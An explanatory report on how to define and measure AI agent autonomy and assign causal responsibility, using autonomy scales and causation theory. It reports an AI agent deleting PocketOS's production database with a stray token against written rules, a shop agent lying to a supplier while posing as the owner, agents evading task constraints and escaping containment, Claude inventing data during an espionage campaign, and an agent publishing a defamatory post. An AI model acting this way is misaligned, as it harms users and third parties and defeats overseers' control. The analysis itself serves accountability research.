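When people say that an AI system did something by itself, they sometimes mean that it had an aim nobody gave it. Chai and Railton, in a paper they updated in July 2026, say that humans still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. They add that this limit is not part of the idea of agency, since animals and people also form and revise their final goals. Osoba's definition is stricter and requires an agent to pursue private goals. The shop's agent would not meet it unless "cut our costs" became its own goal once the owner typed it. That is not absurd, since employees take on their employers' goals and remain agents.

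Sub-goals alone can be surprising. Ranisch and Salloch mention cases in which AI agents rewrote code to get around the constraints on a task. No user asked for that, but it served the task that a user had set. The same is true of reassuring the baker. In both examples the system chose unwelcome means, which is not evidence that it had a final goal that nobody gave it. Chai and Railton stress that AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo, became better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input, and that it found entirely new moves. Even so, its developers had set its final goal, which was to win.

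Training is a more likely source of goals that a user did not set. Crook describes a video recommender that works to maximise watching time whatever its user wants for herself, and he calls such a system adversarial if it does better when she acts against her own considered goals. The recommender's goal is the company's, but Crook adds that the mathematical objective may differ from what the developers intended. If a system pursued an objective that neither its user nor its developer intended, that would probably be the clearest sense in which a current system could have a goal of its own. Yet if a model cannot author commitments, as *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* maintains, it would have acquired that goal through training without adopting it.

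An investigator could look for such a goal in the shop by using the method of the mouse experiment. She would run the agent many times in a copy of the shop, sometimes with the instruction "Cut our costs", sometimes with "Keep our suppliers happy", and sometimes with an instruction unrelated to bakers. If the agent poses as the owner only when that saves money, the aim came from the owner's instruction. If it does so under every instruction, even where that defeats the task, the investigator should look at the training. She would still have to be careful about naming the goal, because the same behaviour might fit "finish every conversation quickly" just as well as "deceive people".

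## What autonomy is and how its degrees are measured

A system is autonomous from someone in some respect, and calling it autonomous tells us little unless we specify both. Knowing where an agent's goal came from does not tell us how autonomous it was. The shop's agent chose whom to drop and what to write independently of its owner, but it depended on her for the goal and the mailbox, and on the developer for everything in the model.

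In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson borrows a comparison from international relations, where a nation's autonomy is the extent of its control over what happens inside its borders. No nation has complete control, because its neighbours affect its costs and its access to resources. A country may also set its own taxes while a foreign central bank sets its interest rates, and averaging its control over the two would make little sense.

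### Freedom and competence

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as in an old man who still lives alone. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers managed them in detail because a mistake would have been very expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it cannot handle.

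A machine's self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A thermostat works well in a living room but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Even when a machine's freedom matches its competence, the people working with it may not know what it is doing or when it will finish. David Woods calls this "strong silent automation".

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* instead defines an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer built in rather than on what it has perceived and learned. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 articles on governing AI agents and found that many authors rely on this account. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned where the dog sleeps is more autonomous than one that follows a factory pattern, even if its owner stands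 over it ready to switch it off.

The criterion is awkward to apply to language models. Nearly everything in a model is learned, but before release and from data the developer chose. If this learned knowledge counts as the designer's, the shop's agent was autonomous only to the extent that it used the invoices, the contract and the baker's reply. If it counts as the agent's own, a chatbot that writes a limerick on request is highly autonomous, which is not what people worried about autonomous AI mean by the term.

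### Goals, means and supervision

Distinguishing goal setting, choice of means and supervision helps determine who is responsible for a harm. Goal setting is deciding what to achieve, and choice of means is deciding how to achieve it. Supervision is a human's real opportunity to see what the system is doing and to stop or correct it.

An AI system's control over its goals, its control over its means, and the degree of human supervision vary independently. A script that copies files every night chooses neither its goals nor its means, and nobody watches it. A coding agent whose user approves each command chooses its means under close supervision. If someone tells the same agent to find something worth improving in the company's software, it also sets some of its own goals, and the user can still approve each command. A system is unsupervised while the person assigned to oversee it is asleep.

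Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured something close to the first two in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. An average of those two figures would describe neither. (Planning here includes which approach to take, so some choice of means is mixed in with the goals.)

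### The ladders

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the human need not follow.
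4. It selects an action, which the human may or may not take.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. It selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. It does the whole job and tells the human only if it decides that the human should know.
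10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, levels 1 to 6 differ mostly in who chooses the action and who can block it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the human afterwards, and level 10 adds the decision whether to do the job at all. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and did not intend the list as guidance for designers.

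Car makers and regulators use the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, SAE J3016. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts it to AI agents in general, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or people directing the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead bases its levels on the role the user plays. The scales use similar numbers, so people may treat their levels as equivalent.

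| Level | SAE J3016 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | Acts only as the principal dictates | (none) |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | Does a single task alone, the rest under direct oversight | Operator: the user plans and works, the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Several functions combined, driver stays engaged | Does a range of tasks, principal stays ready to take over | Collaborator: both plan and work, the user can take over |
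| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, driver ready to take control | Does most tasks, needs input for critical decisions | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice |
| 4 | Drives in specific conditions without help | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver: the user clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Observer: the user reads logs and has an off-switch |

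The terms used in these scales can mislead as much as the level numbers. Feng and colleagues use "operator" to mean a hands-on user, not whoever sets the system running. Their "consultant", at level 3, is the human, but in a scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is the AI, at level 2.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without its user. In their example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the model, tools and request stay the same at every level. At level 1, she does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, they divide the work, and she decides whether to get an article when the agent hits a paywall. At level 3, the agent draws up the plan and she comments on it. At level 4, the agent goes ahead with its own plan but asks her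 for passwords it lacks. At level 5, she just receives a report. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every step.

They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. One agent can use only a calculator, but it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its sums. Another can browse the web, write documents and run code, but it often stops to ask its user what she wants. The second has more agency and less autonomy.

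Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish autonomy from three other dimensions, which they also rate from 0 to 5. One of these, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change with the setting in which it acts. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every setting. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the world only through people acting on its outputs, and 3 if it handles physical objects. In the same three settings, an agent with intermediate powers scores 2, 3 and 4, and one with near-total control scores 3, 4 and 5.

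An agent with no goal scores 0 for goal complexity. An agent that pursues a single goal directly scores 1, and one that needs a longer sequence of actions to reach it scores 2. Agents that break a goal into sub-goals score 3, those that must balance and order many sub-goals score 4, and an agent that generates goals without limit would score 5. Generality ranges from no tasks to one task, related tasks, several domains, most human cognitive domains, and finally all human cognitive domains.

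On these scales, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy. Claude also gets 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo gets 1 because it can affect only a game of Go. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and efficacy, but only 2 for generality.

Reuth Mirsky's scale also has six levels but emphasises an agent's knowledge of its own limits. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. A level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a human before things go wrong. *Agents of Chaos* placed the agents in its experiments at level 2 because they sent email and ran commands unaided but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

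### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

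Crane describes the assignment as a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an API token, which works like a password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. He did not know it could also delete volumes, but all of Railway's tokens had full permissions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

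Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent was working under written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. One rule, as the agent quoted it afterwards, forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Git keeps track of versions of code, so read literally the rule did not cover storage volumes, though its author would presumably have objected to deleting those too. The instructions were against the deletion but the token allowed it, so whether the agent had permission depends on what one means by permission.

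When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises skepticism about the chatbot's own report. That seems right, because a model's stated reasons prove little. The token's reach and the missing confirmation step do not depend on the agent's explanation. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge.

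OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Crane also wrote that the agent acted on its own initiative, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he put more weight on the systems around it.

The ratings below come from applying each definition to Crane's account. He does not say which approval settings were on that afternoon, so the middle column is based on what Cursor advertised: guardrails against commands that could damage production, and human approval for privileged operations.

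| Scale | As advertised | In the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Freedom limited where competence is doubtful | High self-directedness, low self-sufficiency |
| Russell and Norvig | No separate rating | Low, if it acted on an untested assumption |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 | 7 or 8, arguably 10 |
| SAE J3016, by analogy | 2 | No level fits |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 3 | 5, for this one action |
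| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | About 2, in staging | 3 or 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 5 |
| Mirsky | 3, if it asks in time | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other two dimensions are hardly relevant to the episode. The agent would probably score 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality, the same as the older Claude, whether or not the episode had happened.

The last two rows disagree most sharply. Feng and colleagues give a missing credential as an example of an obstacle at which a level 4 agent turns to its user. The PocketOS agent found a token itself instead of asking, which puts it at level 5. On Mirsky's scale, the same failure to ask keeps it at level 2, because a more autonomous agent would have known that it was out of its depth. Feng and colleagues measure how little the human took part, while Mirsky measures the agent's ability, so the label "level 2" could mislead a reader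 into picturing a cautious assistant.

The agent also rates low on Russell and Norvig's criterion, but for a different reason. If its explanation is accurate, it relied on a prior assumption about how Railway's volumes worked when it could have looked this up. Checking the documentation would have made it more autonomous by this criterion.

The agent's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on what one takes the job to be. If the job was the staging task, the agent did what a human had ordered and reported afterwards. That is level 7 if a log on the screen counts as telling the human, and level 8 if Crane had to ask. If the job was the deletion, the agent also decided that it should happen, which belongs to level 10.

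The SAE driving scale fits this case poorly. SAE rates a feature by what its maker designed it to do, so a driver who falls asleep does not turn a level 2 car into a level 4 car. By that rule, an agent whose user should be watching for dangerous commands is at level 2 even when the user isn't watching. A level 4 car needs no driver, but only in the conditions its maker designed it for, and outside them it has to bring itself safely to a stop. Staging was the equivalent of those conditions, and the agent kept going after it left staging.

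On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the token changed efficacy far more than anything else. A resettable staging environment is close to a simulation, so an agent that can make lasting changes there scores about 2 for efficacy. With the token, the same agent could delete live business records. It is unclear how to score that, because a database reached over the internet fits neither their "mediated" environments, where a human must carry the output into the world, nor their "physical" ones, which contain tangible objects. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 partly because it could send requests to other software. One could argue for a 4 because the agent destroyed everything on the volume.

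### Design and practice

Several of the ratings rise between the middle column and the last because a system can exercise a different degree of autonomy from the one it was designed for. The Mars rovers exercised less autonomy than they were capable of, and the PocketOS agent exercised more than its makers advertised.

Human approval is a common source of the gap between an agent's configured autonomy and its actual autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a person approves proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings imply. Because the settings can't show this, the paper lists evidence that might: how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether the screen shows them the consequences. It also suggests testing reviewers by inserting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless,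 with the actions blocked, and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who approves four hundred requests a day in two seconds each is a poor safeguard, even if none of the requests has been bad so far.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if the agent gained a new tool. This rule would have helped PocketOS only if someone had noticed that the stray token amounted to a new tool.

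To find an agent's level, they suggest first running it on a set of tasks without a user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help in successive rounds until the agent passes. The level depends on the least user involvement the agent needed to pass.

The test fits their definition imperfectly. An agent whose software makes it wait for approval will stall in the first round and correctly get a lower rating. But an agent that tends to ask, and carries on if nobody answers, may pass alone and be rated level 5, even though it would treat a user who was present as a consultant. In that case the test measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy. It would also miss an agent that finishes every task but deletes something important along the way, unless the scoring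 penalises that.

### What one number leaves out

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues quote its reasoning that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and that each can divide the work between human and computer differently from one moment to the next. A drone might steer itself while a person chooses what it photographs, so no single level of autonomy applies to the whole drone.

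Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not form a consistent order. It is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher, and a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time, as the PocketOS agent was.

The objection is strongest when a level is used as an explanation or a design plan. Levels are still useful as rough labels, and rule-makers need categories of some kind. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, to help courts judge how much control each party had. That purpose calls for a scale of control alone, because a score that also rose with competence would make control harder to judge.

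Adding more numbers helps only if they measure the right things. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI systems for chemistry research, suggests reporting a human-intervention rate beside the level:

intervention rate = number of mandatory human checks ÷ number of consequential decisions

A workflow with 20 consequential decisions and 4 mandatory checks scores 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The score distinguishes systems that have the same autonomy level but rely on people to very different extents. It does not show where the checks are. Four checks on the wording of a report and four checks before deletions both give 0.2, but only the checks before deletions would have protected PocketOS.

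### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most published ratings describe what an agent could do or what its makers intended. In February 2026 Anthropic reported what users of Claude Code let it do. The company measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

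The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' trust and product changes contributed, and that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. Running time is also a weak guide to how much an agent decides for itself, since the whole PocketOS deletion took no more than a fifth as long as a median turn.

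Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Supervision therefore seems to fall with experience when measured by approvals but rise when measured by interruptions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble, though it suggests that experienced users may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more input anyway.

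Claude also stopped on its own, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of these stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Another 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, which the PocketOS agent failed to do.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls. In a sample of 998,481 calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex work (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. However, some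 customers may have had people check the results later, which Anthropic could not see.

Anthropic's June study, which covers October 2025 to April 2026, counted actions instead of minutes. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Prompts from people who knew the subject of the task well led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices, so the longer unsupervised stretches tended to occur with the users best able to judge the result. The study includes only interactive sessions, not automated runs, which make up a substantial share of use and may have nobody present to interrupt them.

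## Deciding whether a particular harm was caused autonomously

Ratings and averages describe how an agent usually works, which may differ from how it acted when a particular harm occurred. A coding agent that runs for hours without approvals may delete a folder because its user told it to, and a closely supervised one may delete the folder before its user can stop it. To decide whether an agent caused a harm autonomously, an investigator has to establish which acts made a difference to the outcome and whether a human directed the act that did the damage.

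### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) cites the legal scholar Richard Wright's version, in which an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act.

Many acts pass this test in the PocketOS case. The database would have survived if the agent had not guessed, if nobody had left the token where the agent could find it, if Railway had limited what its tokens could do, or if Crane had never assigned the task. So "the agent caused it" and "Crane caused it" are both true. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on a popular program for running AI agents, gives a more ordinary example in which a user asks the agent to organise some project materials and send an update, and confidential information goes to the wrong people. The cause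 might be the vague request, the agent's planning, the plug-in that fetched the documents, or the settings that allowed the message to be sent, and often several of these together.

The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is perfect too, so the bottle would have broken without her. By the but-for test, Suzy did not break the bottle. Nor did any single voter cause Mr. B's victory if he wins an election by 11 votes to 0. This problem is common with AI agents because it is easy to run several copies. If two copies each email the same confidential file to the same wrong client, then by the same test neither email caused the leak.

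Wright's own solution was the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any six votes for Mr. B were enough to elect him and five were not, so each vote was necessary to a sufficient set of six, and everyone who voted for him is a cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harms in systems of several agents, uses the NESS test as its legal standard.

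### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl wanted a definition of causation that left less room for argument about terms like "sufficient". Their definition starts with a model of the situation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates this with a forest fire. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if an arsonist drops a match and FF = 1 if the forest burns, with each variable 0 otherwise. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, then FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, then FF = min(L, MD). The analyst can set any variable by hand, for example MD = 0, and use the equations to calculate the others.

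Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning a supposition about other variables in the model. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter because, supposing that Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw. In symbols, X = x is a cause of the outcome φ in the model M with background facts u if three conditions hold:

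- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- **AC2:** the variables can be split into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, with values x′ and w′ such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

The sign ⊨ means that the formula after it is true in the model, and an arrow means that the analyst sets a variable to a value. AC1 requires that both the supposed cause and the outcome happened. AC2(a) is a looser but-for test, which requires that changing X prevents the outcome when the analyst sets W to w′. AC2(b) checks that W did not make the difference by itself. When the analyst returns X to its actual value, the outcome must occur again, even if the analyst also returns any of the variables in Z to their actual values, z*. AC3 removes irrelevant details, so if Suzy sneezed as she threw,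 the sneeze is not part of the cause.

AC2(b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause if the model includes a variable for whether each rock hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw satisfies AC2(a). But his rock did not actually hit the bottle. When the analyst returns the variable for his rock to its actual value, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so AC2(b) fails. In a simpler model that records only who threw, both throws are causes.

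The verdict therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern considers this an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model describes the world better. He points out that a model of someone's lung cancer with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking was a cause. Likewise, Railway would benefit from a model of the PocketOS deletion that treats the token's powers as background, because that model could not show that they were a cause.

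### Ten agents and one operator

Chockler and Halpern extended the definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause alone. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

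Now suppose an operator launches ten agents to tidy a shared archive, and all ten order its deletion at the same moment. Any one order would have been enough. Let O = 1 if the operator launches the agents, A₁ to A₁₀ = 1 if the respective agents order the deletion, and H = 1 if the archive is lost:

A₁ = A₂ = … = A₁₀ = O

H = max(A₁, A₂, …, A₁₀)

The first agent is decisive only if the other nine do not act, so k = 9 and its score is 1/(9 + 1) = 1/10. Each of the other agents gets the same score. If the operator had not launched the agents, none of them would have acted, so for her k = 0 and her score is 1. With a hundred agents, each would score 1/100, but the operator would still score 1.

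This calculation excludes the contingency in which the operator never launched anything but the first agent acted anyway. Allowing that single change would keep the other nine from acting and raise each agent's score to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of the definition that considers only "allowable" settings, and it seems reasonable to exclude settings in which an agent acts without being launched.

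The operator's and the ten agents' scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The scores also depend on things the agents have no part in, such as how many operators launched them. If two operators had each launched five of the agents, and the agents had done exactly the same thing, each operator would score 1/2 and each agent 1/6. An agent would score 1/6 because the other operator not launching would be one change that removed five of the nine other agents, leaving four to remove individually.

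The operator's degree of responsibility is 1 whether she wanted the archive destroyed or had no idea that the agents could delete it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before acting. If the operator thought there was a 2% chance that all ten agents would delete the archive, and otherwise expected no harm, her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

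The result changes if we use what the person ought to have believed. In another of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he actually believed, but high if he should have read the literature and checked. An operator who ignored a warning that the agents sometimes delete files would be in a similar position.

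The score also doesn't account for duty. Suppose a night guard and a passing cleaner could each have saved the archive alone by pulling the plug in time. A model that includes both people therefore gives each a score of 1, although only the guard had the job of watching the machines. *AUDITA* tries to fix this by tying duties to its variables for things that did not happen. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that judging him morally would also require considering what else he could have done.

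### Acts that break the chain

On every test so far, the operator is a cause, however much the agents chose for themselves, but the law sometimes does not count an earlier actor as a cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held in *Causation in the Law* that a later person's free and deliberate act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of Anne, who negligently spills petrol, and Bob, who throws a cigarette into it. Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but the law does not treat it as a cause if he acted maliciously, even though there would have been no fire without the petrol.

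Philosophers often find this rule strange, since nothing about the petrol has changed. Lipton (1992) writes in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré based it on how people ordinarily talk about causes. People distinguish what caused a fire from things that merely had to be present, such as oxygen.

A model's choice of means could break the chain in this way only if it was "free, voluntary and informed", a phrase that Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* quotes from Hart and Honoré. The PocketOS agent was not well informed, because by its own account it wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That makes it more like the careless Bob, and careless acts do not break the chain. The shop's agent is a better candidate, since it had both the contract and the baker's question when it lied. Whether it acted freely depends on what one thinks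 agency requires. Anyone who agrees with Johnson that computers cannot intend to act should conclude that the lie did not break the chain.

The owner had also delegated the choice of means. If Anne had paid Bob to get rid of her shed "somehow", his free choice to burn it would hardly clear her of responsibility for the fire. An operator has a better argument if the agent broke an explicit prohibition, because she did not delegate that choice.

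She might instead argue that the agent's behaviour was a freak event. In law, a very improbable event also breaks the chain of causation, even if no mind is involved. But, like the excuse of ignorance, this argument depends on how specifically she describes what happened. The event was improbable if described as a lie to a baker, but not if described as an unwelcome email. Each publicised accident also makes it harder to call the next one improbable.

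*Graded Causation and Defaults* explains the case of Anne and Bob by how far each act departs from what is normal. Malice is less normal than carelessness, so people are more inclined to call Bob's malice the cause. This account does not require the later actor to be free. If launching a coding agent is routine and deleting a live database is not, the deletion will stand out as the cause even if the agent is only a machine. The token would stand out too if tokens meant for web domains can't usually delete data. Experiments like those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) are needed to find out which cause people actually pick.

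### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

Giving the percentage of the work that an AI did seems to avoid these difficulties. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which reported that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. Anthropic found that a group it called GTG-1002, which it considered Chinese state-sponsored, had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a handful of them.

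"Tactical" excludes the decisions that humans made. They chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided what data to take. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's estimate that humans had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

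Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the tactical work from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It put the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two figures need not add up to 100 percent, because total effort includes work that is not tactical, such as deciding whom to spy on.

The human share of the work depends on what we count. Anthropic describes one stretch in which Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, and another in which Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. Humans therefore contributed between about 1 and 14 percent of the working time in these examples. Their share of the requests would be close to zero, since the system made several requests a second at its peak. If we count only the decisions to proceed at points that required human approval,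 the human share is 100 percent.

The approvals matter most in deciding who caused a break-in. If the human had refused one, that intrusion would have stopped there, so each approval scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure even though it took only a few minutes. It is also hard to see the model's choices as breaking the causal chain, because the operators authorised each escalation and had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so its acts were not informed.

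Critics challenged the figure on several grounds. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, described the operation as "a hybrid model" in which humans supervised the critical decisions, and she thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them itself. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let others check for the same intruders.

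Anthropic may also have overestimated the AI's share of the work, because it sees only what people do with Claude. Its total would leave out any time the spies spent planning in meetings or using other software. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its results. If that person did the checking outside Claude, Anthropic would not have seen that work either.

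Tentler's doubt about what models can do has not held up. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. Models can clearly carry out long chains of such steps without a person approving them. That makes Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign more believable, but telling whether the AI's share was 90 percent or 60 would require a fuller record of what the humans did.

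### What nobody can check about MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution and the account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw. On 11 February, a post attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. In his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, used personal information from around the internet and presented invented details as fact.

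Shambaugh thought at first that probably no human had told the agent to do this. The programmer Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that someone could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that it was impossible to know from public information, and that Rathbun might even be a human pretending to be an AI.

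Activity data then showed the account working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, though he still could not tell whether its operator had directed the attack. (Even the dates are uncertain. He places the code request within those 59 hours, which began on a Tuesday evening, but Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, date it to the Monday.)

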